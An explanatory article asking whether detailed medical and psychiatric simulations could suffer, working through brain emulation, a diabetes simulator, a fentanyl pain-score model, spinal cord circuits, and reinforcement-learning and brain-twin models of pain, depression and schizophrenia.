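# Could detailed medical and psychiatric simulations suffer?

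## What is a medical simulation, and why ask whether it could suffer?

A medical simulation is a computer model of a body, organ, brain or disease. Researchers use it to test a drug, device or theory before, or instead of, testing it on a patient or an animal. In 2014 Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and philosopher then at Oxford University, asked a question about the most detailed models. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, is it also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse, which exists only as a working software copy of a mouse's brain?

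Pinching a simulated mouse's tail might be wrong for either of two reasons. The first is the cruelty of the person doing it. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, says the same cruel impulse is present whether the mouse is biological or simulated. That could be true even if the simulated mouse felt nothing, just as someone who enjoys kicking a lifelike toy dog reveals something unpleasant about himself. The second reason is the mouse's own pain. In an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg imagined pinching a rat in a cage, which squeals and runs off, and then putting on virtual-reality gloves and doing the same to a simulated rat. He asked whether the second act is as bad as the first. The answer depends largely on whether anything in the computer feels it.

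### Where the question came from

The ethics of animal research has three rules: replacement (avoid animals where possible), reduction (use fewer) and refinement (hurt them less). Computer models offer a way to replace animals, and regulators who plan to cut animal testing count them among their "new approach methodologies" (NAMs), along with cell cultures and organ chips. In the Oxford talk *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) described models growing larger and more accurate until the modeller has a perfect copy of an animal, which would be the ideal laboratory animal. But if an experiment is too painful to do on a living mouse, it may be too painful to do on a perfect copy of one.

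According to Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter*, virtual experiments would let scientists study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. That is a clear gain if the virtual animals feel nothing, but if they do feel something, the experiment has many more victims than before. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports an earlier talk in New York in which Sandberg pointed out that building an accurate virtual animal would probably require experimenting on real ones first.

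Gizmodo traces this concern to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argued in 2003, before Sandberg, that developing conscious software would be deeply unethical. Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants whom researchers had engineered to have mental disabilities in order to study their development. No ethics committee would approve such a project. He thought early conscious machines would have similar deficits and would experience them, but would have nobody on the committee to represent them.

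Sandberg told Live Science that his interest began one evening when he switched off his office computer and realised that he was deleting a neural network. He wondered whether he was killing something, but decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was crushing as he walked across the floor. A sufficiently complex network, though, might be worth caring about. It is hard to define "sufficiently complex", but the kind of copying matters more than the size of the program.

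### Simulation and emulation

In ordinary speech, "simulation" covers any computer model, but the literature on copying brains uses the word more narrowly. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the technical report that set the terms for the field, Sandberg and Bostrom write that a simulation mimics the outward results of a system, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. A simulation can therefore produce the right results without following the same steps as the original.

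A weather model can forecast rain correctly without simulating individual raindrops. It divides the atmosphere into boxes and computes how pressure, temperature, wind and moisture change in each. Raindrops are far smaller than the boxes, so the model uses a formula to estimate the average rainfall they would produce.

A games-console emulator, which lets a modern laptop run a cartridge game from 1990, illustrates the second. The program keeps a copy of what the old console held in its memory and carries out the old processor's instructions on it, one after another. The game plays as it used to, often down to its bugs, because the same sequence of steps produces the picture. But the emulator also leaves out the electronics of the old components. As Sandberg and Bostrom note of computer emulators in general, it copies only what the components do to the stored information.

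Whether a model counts as an emulation or a simulation depends on the level of detail at which it is judged. The weather model follows real physics for large movements of air, so it is something like an emulation at that scale and a simulation below it. The right level depends on what one wants to preserve. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that a computer can reproduce the result of an old machine's arithmetic without repeating every operation, whereas reproducing an analogue video effect may require a detailed model of the circuits. Nobody knows whether reproducing pain would be more like the arithmetic or the video effect.

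Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter, mathematical version. Suppose that a system has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that depends on its inputs I:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

Its output is a function of that state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts in a near enough state, receives the same inputs, and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. The simulation is also an emulation if a one-to-one translation between the two systems' states turns F into f.

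Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a brain model. Two copies of a chaotic system diverge if they start even slightly differently, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model would do something the original brain might have done next, though not exactly what it did.

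*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. But a diary contains far less information than the diarist's brain, and many different inner states could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. A true emulation would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that there is none. Similarly, if the diary is full of misery, the model can write despairing sentences without containing whatever made the diarist despair.

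Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "mind emulation" only for a brain emulation detailed and correct enough to produce the experiences of a mind. They do not claim that every brain emulation meets this definition, so whether a given brain emulation has experiences remains an open question.

### Fidelity and the connectome

Fidelity is how closely a model matches its original. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten dimensions of fidelity and found none that scored highly on all of them. Three dimensions concern outward behaviour: its complexity, whether it holds up in unfamiliar situations, and how long the model can go on learning. The other seven concern inner structure: the share of neurons included, the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types, the detail of each neuron, the speed of the events that the model can follow, plasticity (the change of connections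 with experience), and neuromodulation (the action of chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole groups of neurons respond). Modellers often omit the last two. A headline about a model with millions of neurons therefore covers only one dimension of its fidelity.

The accuracy of a simulation's connections depends on a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. A connectome alone is not enough to build a working model, because the electron microscopes used to make most connectomes reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is or how readily a neuron fires. Modellers have to estimate these properties from recordings of living brains or guess them.

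The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists what a model needs before it counts as an emulation at all:

- nearly all of the brain's neurons
- an accurate connectome
- a diversity of cell types
- at least point neurons, simplified units without shape that sum their inputs and fire at a threshold
- time steps short enough to follow single spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal

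Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model can meet this minimum and still be inaccurate.

In medicine, a model's most useful property is often its predictive validity, meaning how well its results forecast what happens in real patients or animals. More biological detail does not guarantee better predictions. A short equation fitted to good data may predict a drug's effect better than an elaborate model with poorly known settings. This matters for the moral question because a laboratory that wants to replace an animal test needs a detailed copy of a brain only where nothing simpler predicts as well.

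### Nociception, pain, suffering and sentience

"Pain" is as slippery a word as "simulation", and a model may reproduce one part of it without the rest.

Nociception is the detection and processing of harmful stimuli. When someone touches a hot pan, nerve endings in the skin detect the heat and the spinal cord makes the hand pull away before the person feels pain. Nociception can occur without any feeling, as it does in a patient under general anaesthesia whose heart speeds up when the surgeon cuts.

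The affective component of pain is its unpleasantness. A person with toothache can say where the pain is (lower left), what it is like (throbbing) and how strong it is. It is a further fact that the pain is horrible and the person badly wants it to stop. The unpleasantness can go away while the sensation remains, as when some patients on morphine report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them.

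Suffering is any experience that is bad for the one who has it. It includes fear and despair as well as pain. A woman who lies awake dreading the result of a biopsy is suffering, though no part of her body hurts.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A cat lying in the sun is sentient even when it isn't suffering. Without sentience there can be no suffering, however much nociception occurs.

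A program that computes how nerve fibres respond to heat models nociception. Whether it also feels pain or suffers is a separate question, which the name of a variable cannot answer. The distinction between pain and suffering also shows the limits of one proposed safeguard. Sandberg suggested to Ars Technica that researchers might give an emulated animal perfect painkillers by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain. As the article points out, this assumes that pain is an animal's only source of suffering. It would not help with a model of anxiety or depression, where researchers are studying the distress itself.

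### Three kinds of medical simulation

Most medical simulations are models of bodily quantities. A model of diabetes, for example, tracks glucose and insulin in the blood after a meal. An in silico patient is a computer model of a real or typical patient, used to test treatments. A digital twin is a model of one particular person or organ, kept up to date with that person's data. Undark (2020) described the plans of the Avicenna Alliance, a Belgium-based association that promotes virtual clinical trials. Its models would be derived from individual patients and predict how each might respond to a treatment, given differences in metabolism, body weight or underlying illness. A simulated patient of this kind is a set of numbers that change over time. If one is labelled "pain score", the program has calculated it from the other numbers. Nothing in the model works like a nervous system, so the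 case that it could suffer is about as strong as the case that a spreadsheet could.

Models of brain activity or behaviour are harder to judge. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Its makers want to use it to study how damage spreads in Alzheimer's disease and how seizures cross the brain. Mean-field models are far coarser, describing the average activity of a whole brain region with a few equations and simulating no individual neurons. Other models reproduce only behaviour, such as a chatbot that plays a depressed patient for trainee therapists. Each of these reproduces only part of the evidence people use to recognise pain in one another. The chatbot produces a patient's words but doesn't simulate a brain. The cortex model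 simulates patterns of activity but not a complete brain, as it has only about a seventh of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons.

The question is most pressing for attempts to copy a whole nervous system. Their builders want to reproduce the process inside an animal that makes it react to a pinch. If that process also makes the pinch hurt, a successful copy will include it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the exchange between electrical and chemical signals in real neural tissue. A model with no detail below the level of neurons would then miss it. Current attempts also involve the animals whose sentience is most in doubt. Models of the fruit fly's whole brain can predict some of the neural responses behind feeding and grooming. Laboratories face few restrictions on what they do even to living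 insects. For mice and humans, Zanichelli and colleagues find only proofs of concept.

Medical researchers nevertheless have reason to want more detail. Zanichelli and colleagues note that clinicians hope to use brain emulations to test neurological and psychiatric treatments rapidly, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that some mental health experiments could run digitally before anyone tries them on living subjects. A crude model is least likely to be adequate for these uses. Somewhere between the glucose equation and the finished copy of a mouse, a model might begin to matter for its own sake. At what point does adding detail become morally dangerous, and what kind of detail makes it so?

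A second question is how a legal ban on creating suffering minds would affect efforts to replace laboratory animals with simulations. Chomanski describes a range of responses to the risk of artificial suffering, from the outright ban on research into artificial consciousness that Metzinger proposes to the milder safeguards that the philosopher John Basl prefers. The wording of such proposals varies. A narrow ban might stop only a full emulation of a sentient animal, which nobody can yet build. A broad one might cover any brain model that someone could suspect of feeling, and a laboratory would then keep using living mice because the law forbade a simulated mouse that only might feel pain.

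## What do simulated patients and pain models compute?

### The diabetes simulator

Simulated patients have already replaced some animal experiments. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, a computer model of type 1 diabetes, as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that helps tissues take up glucose from the blood, so they have to inject it or use a pump. Researchers wanted to automate this with an "artificial pancreas", in which a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. In the talk *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Cobelli (2022), one of the model's developers, says that researchers used to begin with animal studies before moving on to humans, but the simulator let them go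 straight from simulated patients to clinical trials.

In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain that the user enters a schedule of meals with the carbohydrate in each, then chooses virtual patients, a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and the results to report. The user can also add a new control algorithm. The program then calculates how glucose and insulin change over time. According to *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, the program simulates 24 hours in under two seconds.

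At the centre of the model are two quantities, the glucose in the blood plasma (Gp) and the glucose in the tissues (Gt). *A comparison among three maximal mathematical models of the glucose-insulin system* sets out the equations in full. The one for plasma is:

rate of change of Gp = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1·Gp + k2·Gt

EGP is the glucose that the body produces, mainly in the liver, and Ra is the glucose arriving from a meal. E is the glucose that the kidneys remove. The two terms with k1 and k2 describe glucose moving between the plasma and the tissues, where insulin speeds up its use. Other equations describe how food passes through the stomach and gut, and how insulin passes from under the skin into the blood. In 2013 the developers added glucagon to the model, a hormone that raises blood glucose when it falls too low.

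The remaining term, Uii, is the glucose used by the brain and the red blood cells. The model treats it as constant, and the brain has no other role in the simulator.

A virtual patient is a list of values for the constants in these equations, such as how strongly the liver responds to insulin. The 2008 version included 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The developers drew each patient's values at random from a distribution of plausible combinations. At first they had reliable distributions only for adults without diabetes, so they kept the variation between those people and shifted some of the averages. Random drawing can also produce patients whose bodies could not exist, which the 2013 version discards.

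The simulator's predictions were useful but imperfect. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that real patients in later trials had low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia) much more often than the virtual ones. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that in the early versions a given meal also produced the same glucose curve at breakfast as at dinner. Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) corrected this fault in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* by letting insulin sensitivity vary over the day, which did not require a model of the brain.

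A person with hypoglycaemia may sweat, shake and feel frightened. When a virtual patient's glucose falls below its usual level, a variable named "risk" rises. This variable is a multiplier in the equation for glucose use by muscle and fat, so its rise makes these simulated tissues use glucose faster. The simulator has no variable for hunger, fear or discomfort.

### A pain score

Some simulated patients have a variable called "pain". *An individualized digital twin of a patient for transdermal fentanyl therapy* (Bahrami, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes one such patient model, built to work out when each patient needs a new fentanyl patch. Fentanyl is a strong opioid that doctors give through the skin to people with severe pain, including cancer pain. Too little leaves the patient in pain, while too much can slow or stop breathing.

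The model first calculates how fast the drug diffuses out of the patch and through the skin. It then follows the drug through five compartments, each representing a group of organs. The brain shares a compartment with the heart, skin and kidneys, because the drug reaches all of them quickly. Finally, the model converts the drug's concentration into a breathing rate and a pain score from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst possible pain).

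A simplified, illustrative version of the last step is:

pain = baseline × (1 − C / (EC50 + C))

Here C is the concentration of the drug where it acts, and EC50 is the concentration that produces half of the maximum effect. Bahrami and colleagues use a baseline of 8. With that baseline, when C equals EC50, the fraction is one half and pain falls to 4. At three times EC50, the fraction is three quarters and pain falls to 2.

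The published model raises C and EC50 to the power of 2.71, so that relief sets in more sharply around EC50:

| Drug concentration | Pain, illustrative formula | Pain, with the exponent of 2.71 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Half of EC50 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| EC50 | 4 | 4 |
| Three times EC50 | 2 | 0.4 |

The model's average EC50 is 1.32 nanograms per millilitre, so the bottom row would mean a concentration of about 4. Bahrami and colleagues put the toxicity threshold at 2.

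In the illustrative formula, nothing depends on the pain score, so deleting the line that calculates it wouldn't change how the drug moves through the simulated body. The published model adds a rule that checks the score every eight hours and orders a new patch if it is above 3, so deleting the score there would change the treatment. But the rule stands in for a doctor or nurse, and it works like a thermostat. The virtual patient doesn't guard a sore limb, ask for help or remember what hurt. An earlier version, described in *Predicting transdermal fentanyl delivery using physics-based simulations for tailored therapy*, included feedback from the virtual patient about its pain, but Bahrami and colleagues explain that a random-number generator produced it.

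The researchers tested the newer model on 3,000 virtual patients generated from data on 20 real people with cancer. With a new patch every 72 hours, 57.1% of the virtual patients had a pain score below 3 for more than half of the treatment. When the model set the timing of patch changes, 98.8% did, but the average volume of air breathed per minute fell by 15%.

There is no good reason to think it was wrong to run the comparison just to test a dosing rule. It would have been wrong if those scores were real pain, because the standard schedule would then have left nearly 1,300 patients in substantial pain for at least half of the treatment.

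### Which pain twins exist?

The fentanyl model is working software, although its published test used no live patients. The US military also has a working model, which simulates a patient's path through the health service. *A Patient-Level Simulation Tool to Inform Data-Driven Pain Treatment Decisions and Policy* (2026) describes how it generates simulated patients who resemble the military health system's population in 2016–2019. Statistical models then determine each patient's next event: a visit to primary care or physical therapy, the wait for an appointment, an injection, a prescription, or the end of the pain episode. Planners can change a policy and see the simulated effect on opioid prescriptions or emergency visits. The tool still needs further validation. It treats pain mainly as a reason for using health services, so it represents even less of a patient's body than the fentanyl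 model does.

More ambitious twins are still proposals. In *Digital twin learning health systems and multimodal biomarkers transform pain care*, Mackey, Darnall and Kao (2025) propose models that combine biological markers with live data, forecast how a patient will respond to treatment and update themselves as results come in. They want to build these models on CHOIR, an existing software platform. In *Reshaping Precision Cancer Pain Management with Multimodal Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a twin that would combine a patient's genetic data, scans, tissue images, medical records and self-reported pain. It would estimate which type of pain the patient has and rank possible treatments by how likely they are to work.

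Such a twin would contain far more information about a patient than the fentanyl model does, but most of the added information would improve its classifications and predictions. It would still be a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate it became.

Under the practical definition used by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a digital twin must mimic a particular system, take in new data from it as it changes, predict what it will do, and inform decisions about it. The name suggests a copy of the whole person, and Bahrami and colleagues define a digital twin as containing all of a patient's organs and processes, but their own model lumps the organs into five compartments.

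Tudor, Shargo and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications*, checked 149 studies that claimed to have created or evaluated a human digital twin. Only 18 (12%) met the definition they used. In 17 of these, a person decided whether to follow the model's recommendations. The other, a heart model for an implanted defibrillator, would act by itself, detecting a dangerous rhythm and giving a corrective shock. The most common type among the 149 studies, with 56, was a personalised model that received no updates and did not inform treatment.

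Even 18 may be too high a count. Eight of the studies concern metabolism, but they describe only three different models. Three more are papers on the fentanyl work. Tudor and colleagues describe this work as using pain scores and breathing rates reported by the real patient, but every patient in the 2023 paper was virtual.

Six of the 149 studies modelled the nervous system, and none of those six met the definition of a digital twin. Tudor and colleagues think wearable headsets and brain implants may change this by recording brain activity continuously. For now, the twins that track their patients most closely are mostly models of blood sugar, diet and drug doses.

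### Models of the spinal cord

Other researchers model the nerves that carry and process pain signals. Much of this work concerns the dorsal horn, the part of the spinal cord where nerve fibres from the skin and other tissues arrive. Some neurons there amplify the incoming signals and others inhibit them. Projection neurons then send the result to the brain. This circuit helps explain why a bumped elbow hurts less when you rub it, because touch signals activate inhibitory neurons, which make the projection neurons fire less.

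A simulated dorsal horn lets researchers change one part of the circuit at a time. *Reduction in inhibitory control is sufficient to generate hyperalgesia* (Sousa, Szucs and Aguiar, 2013) shows that weakening inhibition was enough to reproduce hyperalgesia, an exaggerated response to something that normally hurts. *Modeling the daily rhythm of human pain processing in the dorsal horn* (Crodelle, Piltz and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar circuit to explore why people are usually least sensitive to pain in the afternoon, while people with nerve damage are often most sensitive then. *A Computational Model for Pain Processing in the Dorsal Horn* (Crodelle and Maia, 2021) examines how the circuit's response changes when signals in the incoming fibres are delayed or blocked, as they are by nerve damage.

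These models can be quite detailed. *Surround Inhibition Mediates Pain Relief by Low Amplitude Spinal Cord Stimulation* models each neuron in four parts (a dendrite, a cell body, an axon and the region where the axon begins), with equations for the electrical currents in its membrane. The incoming signals follow firing rates that researchers recorded from damaged nerves. This model is far closer in biological detail to a living nervous system than the fentanyl model is.

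But the output is the firing rate of neurons that lead to the brain, and the simulation has no brain for the signals to reach. If someone pinches the foot of a person whose spinal cord has been completely severed, the leg may still pull away, because the cord below the injury still processes the signal, but the person feels nothing in the foot. Since a living spinal cord can do this without the person feeling pain, a simulation of a small part of one is weak evidence of pain, however accurate its membrane currents are.

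Some pain models include parts of the brain. Miller Neilan, Reith and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a 3-D computational model of neurons in the central amygdala*, simulate two types of neuron with opposite effects on pain-related signals to find out which type a drug should target. The region is also involved in emotion, so the model is closer to the affective component of pain, but it covers only two populations of cells in one region. *Computational modeling of peripheral pain*, a commentary on the field, concludes that most or all computational models of pain predict conditions that could lead to the experience of pain but cannot predict the experience itself.

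### Pain as a teaching signal

Another group of models starts from the purpose of pain. Ben Seymour's *Pain*, a 2019 review in *Neuron*, gives the example of a child who touches a hot stove. Pulling her hand away limits the burn, but the main benefit is that she avoids touching hot stoves in the future. On this account, the brain uses pain as a signal for learning how to avoid harm.

Harm often comes at the end of a series of actions, which makes it hard to tell which action was the mistake. Seymour draws on reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent learns from reward and punishment. The agent stores a prediction of future pain for each situation. At each step, it compares that prediction with the sum of any pain that occurs and the prediction for the new situation, then uses the difference to correct the earlier prediction.

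Suppose a child enters the kitchen, reaches for the stove and gets a burn worth 8 units of pain. Her predictions start at 0, and each correction moves a prediction halfway towards what came next. On her first visit, the prediction for "reaching for the stove" rises from 0 to 4. The prediction for "entering the kitchen" stays at 0, because the prediction for reaching was still 0 when she entered. On her second visit, entering is followed by a step with a prediction of 4, so the prediction for entering rises to 2, while the prediction for reaching rises to 6. The prediction of pain has spread to an earlier step, so an agent that chooses the action with the least predicted pain will begin to avoid the stove sooner.

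Without the pain number, the agent in this program would never learn to stop touching the stove. This is the main difference from the fentanyl model, where the pain score can trigger a new patch but the virtual patient learns nothing from it. Seymour also distinguishes pain from nociception in the model, treating pain as the internal signal that changes the agent's predictions.

His account also explains why the same injury can hurt more at one time than at another. If pain exists to control behaviour, the brain should adjust it to the situation, for instance by suppressing it when escape is more urgent than protecting a wound. The fentanyl formula cannot represent this adjustment, because only the drug changes the score.

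There is good evidence that people learn from pain in roughly this way. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a review in the journal *PAIN*, describes brain-imaging studies in which regions associated with reward, including the striatum, also took part in learning about pain. But this evidence doesn't establish that the teaching signal is what people feel. Seymour himself asks whether the signal corresponds to the conscious perception of pain or is separate and subconscious.

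Engineers can build the same kind of signal into a machine. Robots usually respond to nociceptive signals with a fixed reaction, such as pulling back an arm. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, instead used the signals to help a robot learn how to move. In *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface*, an algorithm learned to choose between a more and a less painful electrical stimulus for a human volunteer. A decoder estimated the probability that the volunteer had received the more painful one, and the algorithm treated a high estimate as a punishment. The algorithm therefore learned from pain, but the known pain was the volunteer's, so a signal's role in learning does not show who, if anyone, feels pain.

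### Simulated patients that learn from pain

The 2025 review describes more elaborate agents, which have to infer the state of their own bodies from uncertain signals and decide how to protect themselves. This offers a possible explanation of chronic pain. Someone who injures her back may stop bending, and so never find out that her back has healed and bending is safe. A simulated agent can likewise keep treating its body as injured because its caution prevents it from getting evidence that it has recovered. The review calls this explanation the "information restriction hypothesis".

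*Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* also suggests a medical use for such agents. Researchers could design a program that guides a patient through exercises like those in cognitive behavioural therapy, and find the best guidance by having it interact with a model of the patient. The model would learn as the patient does, and the program would try to steer it towards less avoidance and more motivation. This is still a proposal, but it would combine a simulated patient with a pain signal that changes what the patient does, which current pain twins keep separate. Developers might run the simulated patient thousands of times, including many runs in which the therapy fails.

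An agent of this kind can be so simple that few people would worry about hurting it. The one in the stove example needs only two stored predictions. But unlike the score in the fentanyl model, its pain signal serves some of the functions that pain serves in an animal. Researchers use similar learning models to study depression and psychosis, and the condition they want to reproduce may itself be a form of distress.

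## How much of a psychiatric disorder do simulations reproduce?

A woman with severe depression may stop enjoying food, blame herself for things she didn't do, sleep badly and expect nothing to improve. No current simulation reproduces all of these symptoms. Learning models reproduce some of the choices depressed people make, brain twins reproduce patterns in a patient's scans, and language models reproduce what a patient might tell a therapist.

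### Learning models of depression

Anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, is a main symptom of depression. In many experiments, people with anhedonia respond less to rewards than other people do. This may be because they care less about each reward, or because they care as much but learn from it more slowly. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) tried to separate these explanations using a learning rule like the one in the stove example, but with reward in place of pain.

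After choosing an option, the agent corrects Q, the value it expects from that option:

new Q = old Q + ε × (ρ × r − old Q)

Here r is the reward, ρ is the agent's sensitivity to reward, and ε is its learning rate, between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the reward was worth to the agent and what it expected. If the reward is always the same, Q settles at ρ × r, where the error is zero. Sensitivity therefore affects the value Q settles at, and the learning rate affects how fast it gets there.

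Suppose that three agents start with a Q of 0 and receive a reward of 1 every time:

| Agent | Q after 1 reward | After 3 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 1, learning rate 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Sensitivity 0.4, learning rate 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Sensitivity 1, learning rate 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 1 |

After three rewards, the insensitive agent and the slow one look similar. After ten, the slow learner is well ahead.

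A second formula turns these values into choices:

probability of the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in Q))

The number β, the steepness of choice, sets how reliably the agent picks the option with the higher value. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and β is 3. An agent with a sensitivity of 1 learns values of 1 and 0 and picks the better option 95% of the time. An agent with a sensitivity of 0.4 learns values of 0.4 and 0 and picks the better option 77% of the time. The second agent still prefers the better option, but it picks the worse one nearly five times as often as the first agent does.

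Huys and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this model to 392 sessions from 313 people in six earlier experiments. On each trial, a face appeared on a screen with its mouth visible for a tenth of a second, and the participant reported whether the mouth was long (13 mm) or short (11.5 mm). Correct answers for one of the mouths were rewarded 75% of the time, and correct answers for the other 30% of the time. Participants who weren't sure did better by guessing the mouth that was rewarded more often, and people who respond to reward tend to shift towards that answer.

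Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity, but no measure of anhedonia was associated with a lower learning rate. When Huys and colleagues compared depressed people with healthy ones, a difference in sensitivity explained the data much better than a difference in learning rate. But neither explanation was clearly better than a model in which the two groups did not differ, so modelling could not reliably distinguish a depressed person from a healthy one.

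The meaning of low sensitivity is also uncertain. In the example above, an agent that values the reward fully (a sensitivity of 1) but chooses more erratically (a steepness of 1.2) would pick the better option the same 77% of the time. Huys and colleagues acknowledge that their task cannot distinguish this agent from the one with low sensitivity.

Later results don't all agree. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* found that, among people with depression, those with more anhedonia learned more slowly and were *more* sensitive to outcomes. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* found no impairment when people chose repeatedly among three options. Researchers therefore don't yet know which number in a simulated agent to change to give it anhedonia.

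It would be misleading to call the agent with a reward sensitivity of 0.4 depressed, because its equations are the same as those of a healthy agent that receives 40p where others receive £1. The model also contains nothing that is plausibly bad for the agent. Huys and colleagues tried a version that treated a missing reward as a punishment, but it fitted people's choices much worse. The closest thing to a bad event is a negative prediction error, which occurs when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Once learning has settled, that error is −1 for the healthy agent and −0.4 for the "depressed" one. If these errors were a crude form of disappointment, the "depressed" agent's disappointments would be milder.

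The model also measures "wanting" (how much past rewards influence choice) more directly than "liking" (the pleasure those rewards give). Huys and colleagues note that several studies found no direct link between people's anhedonia scores and how pleasant they find sugar water. The word "depressed" applies to some of the people whose choices the model fits, but not to the agent, which has no pleasure to lose and no low mood, guilt or hopelessness.

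### Fitting a brain twin to a patient

A brain twin is a model that starts from a patient's scans rather than the patient's choices. The European Union's Virtual Brain Twin project aims to use such models to help psychiatrists choose treatments for schizophrenia. According to the *Virtual Brain Twin* web page of EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that coordinates the project, existing antipsychotic drugs do not work well enough for 30–50% of people with the illness. The European Commission is giving the project 10 million euros from January 2024 to December 2027.

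Modellers first divide the patient's brain into regions and estimate how strongly they connect. An MRI scan can show the brain's white matter, the bundles of long nerve fibres that link distant regions. The modellers then give each region a mean-field model. EBRAINS explains that researchers first simulate regions in detail, which can take hours or days, and then use AI methods to reduce these simulations to faster models that keep the essential behaviour.

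A simplified, illustrative equation for region i is:

rate of change of Aᵢ = −Aᵢ + S(Eᵢ + G × sum of wᵢⱼ × Aⱼ)

Aᵢ is the region's average activity and Eᵢ is how excitable it is. The sum adds the activity of the other regions, each multiplied by wᵢⱼ, the strength of its connection to region i. G sets how strongly all the regions influence one another, and S is an S-shaped curve that keeps activity within limits.

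The next step uses functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The program simulates the activity of every region, converts it into the blood-oxygen signal a scanner would detect, and compares the result with the patient's real scan. It then adjusts the settings and repeats the process.

Suppose activity in two of a patient's brain regions has a correlation of 0.6. If the model gives a correlation of 0.3 when G is 0.1, and 0.6 when G is 0.2, then 0.2 is the better setting. But a G of 0.15 with higher excitability might also give 0.6. *Principles and Operation of Virtual Brain Twins* (2026), a review of the method, therefore describes using Bayesian inference to estimate how probable each combination of settings is, given the scans.

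Such a twin represents the illness as a set of altered numbers. *Virtual Brain Twin for personalised treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, the project's report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website, covers the work up to June 2025. By then the researchers had built mean-field models of the hippocampus, thalamus and striatum, and what they describe as the first whole-brain model of schizophrenia with a dopamine system, which most antipsychotics act on. They could turn the dopamine settings up or down and see how activity changed across the simulated brain.

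Nobody knows yet whether this will help patients. In 2025 a magazine of the Max Planck Society reported that the team was still collecting data and refining its models. A clinical trial in Marseille and Munich is due to start in early 2027. The method is further along in epilepsy, where researchers are analysing a trial with 400 patients.

A digital twin that models only the average activity of neurons in each brain region leaves out most of what a patient would call the illness. A man with schizophrenia may hear his neighbour's voice accusing him of theft and be too frightened to leave the house. His twin might reproduce unusual activity in the regions that process sound. But many different patterns of firing neurons produce the same average, so the twin has nothing that corresponds to the words, the neighbour or the accusation.

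The twin also doesn't need these things to be useful. *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (2026) describes a brain twin that identifies targets for brain stimulation in people with tinnitus, a ringing or buzzing with no outside source. That twin works with abnormal patterns of brain activity, and the method doesn't require the twin to hear a sound.

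A digital twin fitted only to brain scans also leaves out the body, though fear involves a racing heart and a tight stomach as well as brain activity. A Japanese project due to run until the 2029 financial year, Brain/MINDS's *Mesoscopic level digital brain model toward novel therapeutic interventions for mental disorders*, plans to combine signals from the outside world with signals about the body's position and internal state. If feelings depend on the brain's monitoring of the body, as some theories hold, adding these bodily signals would matter more than using more detailed brain scans.

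### Twins made of neurons

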